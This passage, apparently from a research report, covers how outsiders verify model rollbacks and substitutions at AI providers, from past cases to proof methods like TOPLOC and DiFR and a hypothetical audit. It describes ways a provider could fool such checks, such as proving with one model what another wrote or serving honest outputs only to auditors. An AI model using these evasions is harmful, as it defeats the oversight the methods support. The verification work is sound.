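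### Google's redirected version names

In early May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, named 05-06 for its date. 9to5Google quotes Google's announcement that the previous version, 03-25, "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". Developers who had chosen 03-25 to keep the March model therefore began receiving the May model. A company faking a rollback would also serve a different model under the old name, but Google announced the change.

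Google's sentence settled the main question on the day of the release, but some details remained unclear. Developers tried to work them out from the modelVersion field in the service's replies. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that the redirection had seemed to work shortly after the release, but that by late on 7 May replies from the free experimental version carried the March name again, and their quality also suggested the March model.

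Google later redirected the May version's name too. In another forum thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer asked whether Google had done this silently. The customer suspected it only because the answers had become less detailed and less accurate. A reply that appears to come from Google staff confirmed that 05-06 now redirected to gemini-2.5-pro.

An auditor could have supported that guess without any saved replies by running an equality test, which means sending the same prompts to both names and checking whether the answers seemed to come from one distribution. Showing that the March name no longer led to the March model would also have required replies from the March model. An auditor may still have been able to collect some, because one user in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* said that the March version remained available through Vertex,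 Google's cloud service. Any difference between the two services would have complicated the comparison.

Some people noticed declines in the newer version outside coding, especially compared with the March version, 9to5Google reported when Google released its next update in June.

### Changes to Claude Code

Complaints also exposed changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in spring 2026. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls a wave of complaints after Anthropic quietly made changes that developers said degraded the tool. These were apparently the complaints that led Anthropic to disclose the lower default reasoning effort, which its critic at Tech Trenches says had lasted about five weeks.

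A test of the model's identity might well have found nothing, but a daily count of the tokens used on a few fixed tasks would probably have shown the drop within a day or two. Developers could then have raised the setting themselves and checked whether performance recovered.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a restriction that it disclosed in writing but hid whenever it was applied. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a few vetted partners, but has extra safeguards. Software classifiers look for requests on sensitive subjects. When one detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, the service openly passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic handled requests about building frontier language models differently.

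The original rules for those requests appeared in the system card, a 319-page safety document published with the model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes them at length. They covered work such as pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Users would not see the safeguards, and Fable 5 would not hand the request to another model. Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as:

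- prompt modification, which alters the text that reaches the model;
- steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest unchanged.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30 percent of their requests would have received weakened answers. The share would be smaller if, as seems likely, AI developers send more requests than most customers.

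People discovered the limits from a written passage, without needing a test. Willison credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage, and Goldman reports that a backlash was building within hours of the release. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objected that Anthropic had underhandedly reduced his access to a leading model. On 10 June Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguards visible.

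*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said it would have needed more time to make a visible safeguard robust, because users can probe it for weaknesses. It could release a hidden one sooner and target it more narrowly, with few false alarms. The company now said that choosing the hidden safeguard had been the wrong tradeoff.

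#### Weakened answers or a different model

Press reports disagree about what the first version did. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that flagged requests went to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests and that Anthropic had not documented the restriction.

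The original passage contradicts both reports. It ruled out a fallback to another model, and it was the documentation that Engadget thought was missing. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the same list of methods as Willison. The revised edition of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes the first version of the limits as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and says that forwarding requests to a weaker model replaced it. **Anthropic therefore planned to weaken Fable 5's own answers, and began sending these requests to Opus 4.8 only after the criticism.** The reporters may have confused the hidden limits with Fable 5's other safeguards, which did use a fallback.

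Anthropic removed the original passage when it revised the card on 11 June. The card's changelog records the replacement, but the original wording is now available only in copies other people saved. An auditor should therefore save a provider's documents as well as its model's replies.

#### Whether a test could have found the limits

If Anthropic had kept the limits secret, most fingerprint tests would have missed them. A request for a random number would not have triggered the classifier, so the answer would have come from an unmodified Fable 5. Even an auditor who sampled ordinary requests at random would have needed nearly 10,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of including an affected one. A panel of randomly chosen organizations would have needed at least 2,995 members for the same chance of including an affected organization.

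An auditor also could not have compared Fable 5 with an earlier, unrestricted version, because the limits were there from the first day. Mythos 5 would have made a good reference, but only Anthropic and its partners had access to it.

A capability test about training language models would have had a better chance of detecting the restriction. The auditor could write each task in two forms, one about training a language model and one posing the same engineering problem in another field, such as weather simulation. Suppose Fable 5 solved 25 percent of the tasks only in the weather form and 5 percent only in the language-model form. By the formula for paired tasks, 51 pairs would give the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting that 20-point gap. The auditor would also have to run the pairs on an unrestricted model to check whether the language-model form was simply harder.

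This test would have required someone to suspect the right subject, and the 20-point gap is an assumption. A clumsier restriction might have been easier to notice. Anthropic says early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. By its measures, the launched version caused no more apparent distress in the model than running without the safeguards.

#### The visible replacement

Under the new rules, Anthropic's apps send a flagged request to the latest Opus model (Opus 4.8 in June) and notify the user. On the main developer interface, the service blocks the request and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback.

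Outsiders can test part of this arrangement. Opus 4.8 was also available under its own name, so an auditor could collect a fresh reference sample and compare it with the fallback replies. Anthropic's promise that users will see a notice every time is much harder to verify, because if the service secretly weakened some other answer, the auditor would not know which reply to examine.

Visible fallback can severely restrict a model while barely changing its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so an auditor who checks only general programming scores could miss it. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 scored 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems, and Mythos 5 scored 80.3 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent. Anthropic attributes gaps of this kind to the safeguards. On cybersecurity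 tasks, however, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 was far ahead on skills such as writing exploits.

### Resellers of closed models

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't document where their answers come from. The researchers started with code published alongside papers from two 2024 conferences and traced 17 services used in 187 academic papers. The operators of 15 of these services did not clearly identify themselves.

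Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models at each of three popular services (24 endpoints), using the developers' own endpoints as references.

| Test | Result on the commercial endpoints |
|---|---|
| LLMmap, best match | 11 of 24 (45.83 percent) matched a different model |
| LLMmap, distance | 3 more (12.5 percent) matched the right model but were unusually far from the reference |
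| Model Equality Testing | 40 of 66 comparisons found a difference at a threshold of 0.05 |
| Variation in response times | More than twice the official endpoint's in 17 of 48 comparisons |

If every endpoint had served the advertised model unaltered, the equality test would have flagged only about three of the 66 comparisons by chance. So the differences are real, although a changed wrapper could explain some of them.

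Zhang and colleagues also measured error rates on six endpoints they set up, three honest and three with substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions, compared with 4.67 percent and 18.67 percent for the equality test. In one substitution, which resembles a fake rollback, they served Gemini 2.5 Flash under the name of its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. LLMmap missed that swap 6 percent of the time and the equality test 21 percent. These two models may be easier to tell apart than most successive versions, because only the newer one reasons before answering.

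The 11 mismatches are weaker evidence about which models the services were running. LLMmap's closest match for two endpoints sold as GPT-5 was GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but both scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. A model that small would be very unlikely to come so close, so LLMmap probably misidentified the substitute. The equality test did find that both endpoints differed from the official one.

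In four other cases, the apparent substitute was a newer or larger model than the one advertised. For example, GPT-5-mini at one service looked like GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at two services looked like 2.5 Flash. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make such a swap, but might if the advertised model were unavailable. Some of these matches could also be errors.

The opposite problem appeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. LLMmap identified the model correctly at all three services, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent there, compared with 83.82 percent at Google's own endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning. They also mention that shortening the context or altering prompts can damage performance without changing the model.

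No service has confirmed or explained these results. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the operators because they might have changed their endpoints in response. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the paper was finished. The paper treats a fingerprint match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and makes no claim about the operators' intent.

### What exposed each change

| Change | First public sign | What settled the matter | Time taken |
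|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update and rollback | Users' complaints | OpenAI's statements | Four days |
| Gemini 03-25 redirected | Google's announcement | The same announcement | None |
| Gemini 05-06 redirected | A customer's suspicion | A reply on Google's forum | Unknown |
| Lower reasoning default in Claude Code | Users' complaints | Anthropic's disclosure | About five weeks |
| Hidden limits on Fable 5 | The system card | The system card | Hours |
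| Suspected substitutions at resellers | Researchers' tests | Nothing yet | Unresolved |

Whenever a developer changed its own model, outsiders relied on the developer's account to settle what had happened. They had good reason to believe OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies were admitting something embarrassing. A company that announces a rollback to satisfy a rival or a regulator deserves less trust, because it benefits from being believed.

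Complaints exposed a change fastest when it affected nearly everyone and was obvious in the replies. They would have been poor at exposing limits as narrow as Fable 5's, and the critics in that case were reacting mainly to a document. The known cases are also a biased sample, because the public would probably not have heard about a company that secretly weakened 0.03 percent of answers and never wrote it down.

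Version fields such as modelVersion helped developers follow the redirection, but only because Google was not trying to hide it.

Statistical tests have been most useful when sellers offered no explanation, as in the 2024 audit of Llama endpoints. They have been better at finding anomalies than explaining them, and the resemblance between Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model also remains unexplained. In the clearest success, B3IT detected Together AI's switch from one Mistral model to another. The company's public changelog confirmed the switch, but Together AI had no reason to hide it.

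**Outsiders did not confirm a rival's rollback by fingerprinting in any of these cases.** GPT-4o offered the best opportunity. Users could see whether the flattery had faded, but OpenAI says that Sunday's change to the system prompt had already reduced much of the harm before the old version returned. If OpenAI had changed only the prompt and announced a rollback, many users might have believed it. To check, an auditor would have needed replies saved before 24 April and a test that could distinguish restored weights from a new prompt.

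## What limited cooperation from the provider would add

In most of those cases, outsiders relied on the company's word. A company that wants a rival to believe it rolled back a model can make the claim easier to check. The least intrusive step is to keep an old model online, and the most intrusive is to let outsiders work inside the company.

### Keeping the old snapshot available

The provider can keep serving the old snapshot under a dated name after a newer model replaces it. An auditor can then collect fresh replies from the snapshot at any time, so the reference sample doesn't have to be small or outdated. The auditor can also query the snapshot and the current model in the same hour, so the two sets of replies aren't separated by months of server changes.

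The comparison shows only that two of the company's endpoints match. If the company served the new model from both, an equality test would find no difference, and the auditor would need replies saved in the spring to detect the switch. A copy on an independent host is better evidence, because the company would need the host's help to deceive the auditor.

### Log probabilities and fixed seeds

If the provider shared log probabilities, the auditor could use log probability tracking, the most sensitive of the monitoring methods. The provider could also let customers set the seed, the number that determines the random draws, and publish how its software uses the seed. The same weights should then produce nearly the same text for the same prompt and seed.

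The match is only approximate because of rounding on the servers. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which one prompt, sent 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different replies. An auditor who demanded identical text would therefore accuse honest providers.

These measures reduce random variation, but the company still produces every number the auditor sees. It could return genuine log probabilities only to suspected auditors. It could also serve the promised model at a temperature of zero, where *DiFR* notes that checks are easiest, and another model at all other temperatures.

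### Committing to the weights

A company can publish a cryptographic hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. Nobody can feasibly construct different weights with the same hash. If the company published the hash while the spring model was its main product, it could not later present another model's weights as the spring version.

A hash first published on the day of the rollback is much weaker evidence, because it could belong to any model. A checker with access to the weights can partly make up for this by running the model on the prompts saved in the spring and comparing its replies with the ones saved then.

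The commitment should also cover the system prompt, sampling software and routing rules, since the company could otherwise alter the service without changing the weights. A quantized copy has a different hash, so an honest company needs a separate commitment for each format it serves. Even a complete commitment doesn't show what the endpoint is running.

### Recomputing sampled answers

Recomputation can connect the committed weights to the answers that customers received. It has five steps:

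1. The company records each request with its answer, seed, settings and system prompt, and immediately sends the checker a hash of the record.
2. The checker picks some of the hashes at random, and the company hands over those records. It can't rewrite them, because they would no longer match the hashes.
3. The checker confirms that the weights match the published commitment and loads them on a trusted machine.
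4. The checker feeds each prompt and its recorded answer through the model in a single pass. This is faster than writing the answer again one token at a time.
5. The checker measures how far the results differ from the company's record, and whether the difference exceeds the variation among honest servers.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing records by their hashes. The company would then have to store only the chosen records, which limits the risk to customers' privacy. The paper estimates that even storing every request for a month would add about 0.01 percent to the cost of answering it.

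#### TOPLOC

The designs differ in what the checker compares. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's final hidden state. Every 32 tokens, the provider's software saves the 128 largest values of that state, packed into 258 bytes. The checker recomputes them and counts how many differ in their exponent, the part of a stored number that gives its rough size. Large values are the most useful because rounding disturbs them least.

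The checker rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining values differ too much in their finer digits. Honest runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They chose the limits after studying some of the same measurements, which makes the result look better than it is, but the gap between 28 and 125 is wide. More importantly, they compared clearly different models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, rather than successive versions of one model. They warn that slight fine-tuning is much harder to detect and that 8-bit inference is only narrowly distinguishable from 16-bit.

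*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a practical use of TOPLOC in a project that trained a reasoning model with the help of computers its organizers didn't control. Validators used TOPLOC to check the work up to 100 times faster than the machines had produced it. They could also check a random selection of batches, with rewards for valid work and penalties for invalid work. Since the machines' operators didn't know which batches would be checked, they had a reason to be honest about all of them.

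For a rollback audit, TOPLOC has a serious loophole. It can show that the old model processed a text, but not that the old model wrote it. A company that owns both versions could have the new model write the answer, then run the old model over the finished text to produce a valid proof. This would take one fast extra pass per answer. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a similar loophole, in which a small model writes the text and a large one supplies the proof.

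#### DiFR

Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, closes the loophole by using the seed. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so the checker can reproduce it. For each recorded token $t$, the checker computes

$$\delta = \max_i(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$ under the committed weights, $g_i$ is the noise and $T$ is the temperature. If the recorded token is the one the checker expected, $\delta$ is zero.

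The earlier model picks "seven" with a probability of 60 percent, "three" with 30 percent and "four" with 10 percent. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, can serve as the scores. If the temperature is 1 and the seed gives noise of 0.20, 0.85 and 0.10, the totals are −0.31, −0.35 and −2.20, so the model should answer "seven". If the recorded answer is "three", $\delta$ is only 0.04, and rounding could explain it. If the recorded answer is "four", $\delta$ is 1.89, which rounding is very unlikely to cause, whereas a test without the seed would have to accept "four" as an answer the model gives one time in ten.

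The customer or auditor should choose the seed. Otherwise, the company could try many seeds until one made the old model give the same short answer as the new one.

With honest servers, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The checker therefore averages $\delta$ over many tokens, limiting the influence of extreme values, and sets the alarm threshold from honest runs on several kinds of hardware. The table gives the approximate number of tokens needed to detect each change in two models with 8 billion weights, when the threshold allows false alarms on at most 1 percent of honest batches. The table also covers Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed hidden states much as TOPLOC does.

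| Departure from the claimed setup | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 100 to 500 | 1 to 4 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 | Not detectable |
| Stored attention data at 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | About 4 (Llama only) |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand at most | Not detectable |

Activation-DiFR needs far fewer tokens, but it has the same loophole as TOPLOC because it doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

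The results were less clear for a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights. Token-DiFR could not reliably detect the small temperature change when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware, though it could if the checker copied the provider's setup. One widely used serving program differed from another about as much as an 8-bit copy of the stored attention data did, and the researchers left it out of the main comparison. As with the tolerance in an equivalence test, someone has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable.

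If the provider won't support seeds, the checker can measure how probable each answer is under the committed weights. This takes roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect changes such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature. Token-DiFR also hasn't been tested with speculative decoding, which many providers may use.

Baker and colleagues prefer to remove the variation rather than allow for it. The company would record the seeds, rerun whole batches together and use integer arithmetic, which avoids most rounding differences. They think this would make exact replication feasible. *DiFR* accepts that exact replication can work on fixed hardware, but expects statistical checks to remain necessary because real services use many kinds of processors and software.

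### What recomputation adds to an output test

Limited cooperation would help most in detecting diverted traffic. The quantization results make it plausible that a few hundred tokens are enough to show that the committed model didn't write an answer, although neither paper tested successive versions of a model. If they are enough, and 299 randomly chosen records all pass, the checker can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the recorded answers came from another model. An output test on two similar models might need tens of thousands of replies to reach the same conclusion.

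Rerunning 299 answers of 500 tokens each would cost less than a dollar at typical prices, not counting the cost of protecting the weights. But a 1 percent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about three of the 299 answers even if all were honest, so the checker needs a stricter threshold for judging single answers.

The records also come from all customers, so the checker could discover that 20 large customers were secretly receiving the new model. This works only if the log is complete, since the company could leave those customers out. Baker and colleagues suggest that, for privacy, large customers could keep their own records and submit them on request. A checker could also use such records, from any customers willing to help, to look for requests missing from the company's log.

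The company may also hesitate to hand over its weights, even for an older model. Baker and colleagues propose a small computing cluster that both sides secure. The checker would supply and control the chips, while the company would monitor everything leaving the cluster and let out little more than the result of the check. Such clusters are still a proposal, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order".

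Cryptographic proofs could in principle let the company keep its weights secret, but Ong and colleagues calculate that one such method would take about 23 days to prove a single 2,000-token answer and another 18 days to check it. Hardware attestation, which Cai and colleagues favored, is much faster. But it is evidence only of what a particular machine runs, and Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust.

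### Why the verification overviews look beyond outputs

Both overviews ask how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues discuss tests of public products mainly in a footnote, where they give three objections. The tests miss systems the public can't reach. A dishonest company might recognize the tests from the prompts or the sender's network address, although the researchers concede this may be difficult. And a model's behavior doesn't reveal its training history, such as whether someone deliberately removed its safeguards.

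Their six layers of verification are security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. None of these relies on public outputs alone. The approaches that Scher and Thiergart summarize also depend mostly on access to chips, data centers or staff. For example, authenticating a safety evaluation would involve using secure hardware to confirm that the evaluated weights and code are the ones in deployment.

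How much checking is needed depends on what the company has promised. According to Baker and colleagues, a rule that a company must run the model it claims to run requires only a check that its declared answers are genuine, which recomputation can provide. A promise to stop large-scale use of the newer model everywhere is much harder to verify, because the checker must also establish that known data centers aren't doing undeclared work and that the company has no hidden ones.

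Scher and Thiergart similarly point out that monitoring a deployed model requires knowing where every copy is. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving a data center and then watching that data center closely. Most of the technology they describe needs years of development, but they argue that physical inspections can often take its place.

### Evaluators inside the company

The largest doubt that recomputation leaves is whether the company still uses a stronger model privately. An evaluator embedded in the company, with continuing, employee-like access, could address this by inspecting the routing rules, comparing the weights on the servers with the published hash, and asking staff which models they use. The evaluator could also record reference samples from unreleased models, which no outside fingerprint library contains.

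Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and had begun working with them by November, according to Amodei. He proposed a law requiring such evaluators. Without it, a company that grants this access can presumably withdraw it.

Evaluators can still miss a system that nobody mentions to them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, so a company would have trouble hiding a project that large from its employees. But running a finished model on a small scale takes only a few people, and Baker and colleagues think staff interviews and whistleblower programs are unlikely to detect it reliably.

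A rival also has to trust the evaluators. It would have more reason to do so if they published the hash they checked, how many answers they recomputed and how many failed. Outsiders could then compare those results with their own tests of the public endpoint.

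## A worked audit from baseline to verdict

An outside team that gets no cooperation from the company can still combine several of these methods into one audit. The following example is hypothetical. **All its dates, counts, test results and prior probabilities are illustrative, except where the text credits a figure to a named source.**

A company announces that at 09:00 UTC on 2 March 2027 its public endpoint switched from version B back to an earlier model, version A. An outside team saved several thousand replies from A in October and from B in January, along with token counts, response times and scores on private tasks.

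### Fixing the claim and the error limits

The team first writes down the claim it will test: the endpoint now serves version A to every customer at every setting. It also needs a specific alternative, and its main one is that the company still serves B under A's name. ENFSI (2015), a European network of forensic laboratories, advises examiners to weigh findings against at least one pair of competing explanations, because nobody can judge the value of findings against a single explanation. An unrelated model would be easier to rule out and would produce more impressive numbers, but ENFSI warns against choosing an alternative for those reasons, and nobody suspects the company of serving an unrelated model.

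The team then fixes the prompts, the number of requests and the decision rule before it contacts the endpoint, as Zhang and colleagues do in IRIS. It will send 250 requests, ten for each of 25 prompts, in random order so that an interruption doesn't remove all the replies to one prompt. The prompts cover ordinary prose, programming and chat. In the Llama audit by Gao and colleagues, one Fireworks endpoint passed the test with Wikipedia extracts but failed it with programming and chat prompts. If the team uses a gateway, it also fixes the provider and turns off automatic fallback to others, as Fang and colleagues did.

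The main test compares the endpoint with A at a threshold of 0.05, and the team will report relabelling only if the endpoint fails it. An honest company therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of being falsely accused, provided its servers and wrapper haven't changed. If the team would accuse the company for failing any one of three tests, it would have to divide the threshold by three, as Gao and colleagues did for their three kinds of prompt.

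Bruckner had registered a limit of 12 tokens per reply but raised it to 16 after several endpoints rejected the lower limit. Bruckner disclosed the change in the paper and explained why it couldn't affect the results. If the team has to change its plan, it should do the same.

### Checking the date

The team has been sampling the endpoint every six hours since January. Running an ordinary test on each new sample would produce too many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on monitoring automated evaluations, tried this with a threshold of 0.05 and no correction for repeated testing. The test raised false alarms on 75 percent of unchanged data streams in one dataset and 67 percent in another.

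From the claimed date onward, the team instead uses e-values, the basis of Stability Monitor's alarms, and will declare a change if their product reaches 20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the condition for multiplying them: if nothing has changed, each new value must average at most 1, whatever the earlier values were.

Suppose the daily values for 2, 3 and 4 March are 3.2, 2.5 and 4.0. Their product is 32, so the team declares a change on 4 March. The stored samples show that the replies shifted between 06:00 and noon on 2 March. The date fits the company's claim but only weakly supports it.

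### How much one result is worth

Suppose the main test finds no difference between the endpoint and A. The value of that result depends on how often it would occur under each explanation. Before contacting the endpoint, the team ran 1,000 trial audits on batches of saved replies from A and 1,000 on batches from B.

| Result (illustrative counts) | Batches from A | Batches from B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
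| No difference found from A | 950 | 240 | 4.0 |
| Different from B | 760 | 50 | 15.2 |
| Both results together | 740 | 30 | 24.7 |

The test wrongly rejects A 5 percent of the time. It detects B 76 percent of the time, the power Gao and colleagues measured for one pair of sibling Llama models. The probability of finding no difference from A is therefore 0.95 if the endpoint serves A and 0.24 if it serves B, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.24, or about 4.

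Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what someone believed beforehand:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

Someone who thought A and B equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with about 4 to 1, a probability of about 80 percent for A. The same result moves a rival government that gave the company's claim only a 20 percent chance from odds of 1 to 4 to about 1 to 1, or 50 percent.

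On a verbal scale from the Dutch forensic institute, reproduced by the US standards agency NIST, a ratio between 2 and 10 means the findings are only "slightly more probable" under one explanation than the other. A failed test would be stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.76/0.05, or about 15, in favor of B.

ENFSI recommends checking how much such a ratio depends on its assumptions. Zhu and colleagues found false-positive rates of up to 14 percent when only the hardware differed. At that rate, the ratio for a failure would fall from 15 to about 5. The ratio for a pass would fall only from 4.0 to 3.6, because it depends mainly on the test's power.

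The team should report the ratio rather than a probability that the company is honest. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, warns experts about the "transposed conditional". In this audit, that mistake would be concluding that A is four times as likely as B because the result is four times as likely under A. The conclusion follows only if A and B were equally likely beforehand.

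### Combining results from the same answers

Suppose the team also compares the same 250 replies with those saved from B and finds a difference. That result alone has a ratio of about 15. In the trial audits, the two results together have a ratio of about 25. Multiplying the separate ratios, 4 and 15, would give 60, which is too high.

Multiplying is wrong because the same accident can affect both tests. A batch from B may contain unusual wording that makes it look less like B and more like A. If the two results were independent, only 12 of the 1,000 batches from B would have produced both, but 30 did. In the extreme case, running one test twice on the same replies would produce the same result twice, and the second result would add no evidence.

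Cai and colleagues suggested combining several weak signals to make audits more robust. The safest way to do this is to treat the whole set of tests as one test and count how often saved batches from each version produce the complete pattern of results. If there are too few saved replies for that, the team can express each result as an e-value and average the e-values. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that an average of e-values is itself an e-value, as is a product of independent e-values. If three tests on one batch gave e-values of 12, 6 and 3, the average would be 7, well below the 20 needed for a threshold of 0.05. The product would be 216, which would greatly overstate the evidence because the tests share a batch.

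New requests provide new evidence. Zhang and colleagues treat separate requests as independent, but not the tokens within one reply, so they count requests to measure how much evidence they have. However, if the team compares two new batches with the same saved sample from A, any flaw in that sample affects both comparisons. The team can reduce this problem by comparing each batch with a different half of the saved replies.

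### Tokens, timing and tasks

In this example, versions A and B use different tokenizers. A fixed passage came to 500 tokens under A and 460 under B. The team sends the passage again and notes the reported token count, then checks that count by limiting a reply to 50 output tokens and seeing where the text stops.

The average interval between tokens was 22 milliseconds under A and 14 under B, and it is now 17. Hardware or server load could explain the difference from either version, so the team reports the timing but gives it no weight.

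Next, the team reruns 400 private tasks at the highest reasoning effort, which is enough tasks to detect a ten-point fall in the solve rate. In the saved records, A solved 240 of them and B solved 280. The team also runs a separate set of 20 tasks that B solved on every attempt and A never solved.

### Repeating the audit from other accounts

The team ran its first tests from a declared audit account. It now repeats the text comparisons from three ordinary accounts in different regions, and 12 customers volunteer to send the same prompts from their own. Even if the 12 were a random sample and all their results matched, the team could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the company serves something else to no more than about 22 percent of its customers.

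### Results that support a rollback and results that expose relabelling

The table shows two possible outcomes of the audit.

| Check (illustrative results) | Rollback | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Change date | Alarm on 4 March, shift on 2 March | No alarm by 16 March |
| Comparison with A | No difference found (p = 0.41) | Different (p = 0.003) |
| Comparison with B | Different (p = 0.002) | No difference found (p = 0.38) |
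| Tokens in the fixed passage | 500 | 460 |
| Tasks solved out of 400 | 244 | 276 |
| Tasks solved out of the 20 that only B had solved | 1 | 17 |
| Other accounts | Same results | Same results |

In the rollback outcome, the model failed 60 tasks that B had passed and passed 24 that B had failed. The score fell by nine percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 13. Customers using these accounts therefore lost some capability on this kind of task. The low score is weak evidence of which model is running, because the company could have told B to underperform. The text comparisons and token counts are better evidence that the model is A or a close copy of it.

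The relabelling outcome allows a firmer conclusion. A new system prompt might change A's replies, but it wouldn't give A the tokenizer of B or enable it to solve 17 tasks it had always failed. The team can report that these accounts were receiving B, or a model very close to it, after the company said it had withdrawn B. It can't establish from the replies whether the company lied or a planned switch failed.

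### A match with version A that hides selective serving

Suppose the company restored A for most customers but still serves B to 20 large ones. None of those 20 is among the volunteers, so the team gets exactly the results in the rollback column.

It is still correct to conclude that the tested accounts received A, but it is now false that the company returned its endpoint to A for every customer. Forensic scientists similarly distinguish the source of a trace from the activity that left it. ENFSI warns that readers can mistake a large ratio about the source for strong support for a claim about the activity. Here, the ratio of 25 applies only to the source of the replies the team received.

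More of the same tests can't correct this. Suppose someone initially assigns probabilities of 40 percent to a complete rollback, 40 percent to relabelling and 20 percent to selective serving. The combined result "no difference from A, different from B" has a probability of 0.74 under either a complete rollback or selective serving, and 0.03 under relabelling.

| Explanation (illustrative probabilities) | Before testing | After one batch | After ten independent batches |
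|---|---|---|---|
| Complete rollback | 40% | 65% | 67% |
| Relabelling | 40% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| Selective serving | 20% | 32% | 33% |

The tests almost rule out relabelling, but a complete rollback is still exactly twice as likely as selective serving, as it was at the start. Each batch's results are equally likely under both of those explanations (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they don't change the relative odds. A thousand more batches from the same accounts would still leave the probability of a complete rollback at two thirds.

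The team would have strong evidence against the company's claim if one of the 20 large customers sent the team's prompts from its own account and the replies matched B. Inspecting the routing rules or recomputing a random sample from a complete log could also reveal the arrangement.

### Wording the verdict

The report should describe only what the team observed. The Forensic Science Regulator points out that an examiner who reports finding no trace of a substance is stating a fact, while one who reports that the substance was absent may not be. Likewise, an auditor can report finding no difference from A, but not that no difference exists.

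The team can express the uncertainty in a likelihood ratio as a range, one of the formats in *Communicating uncertainty*, guidance from the forensic research center LRCFS. Only 30 of the 1,000 trial batches from B produced the combined result, so the ratio of 25 could plausibly be from about 17 to 35. The real uncertainty is somewhat wider because the trials reused the same saved replies.

The team should publish its raw replies with their times and request identifiers, as Bruckner did, so that the company can check or dispute the findings. For the rollback outcome, the verdict could read as follows, with every name, date and number illustrative:

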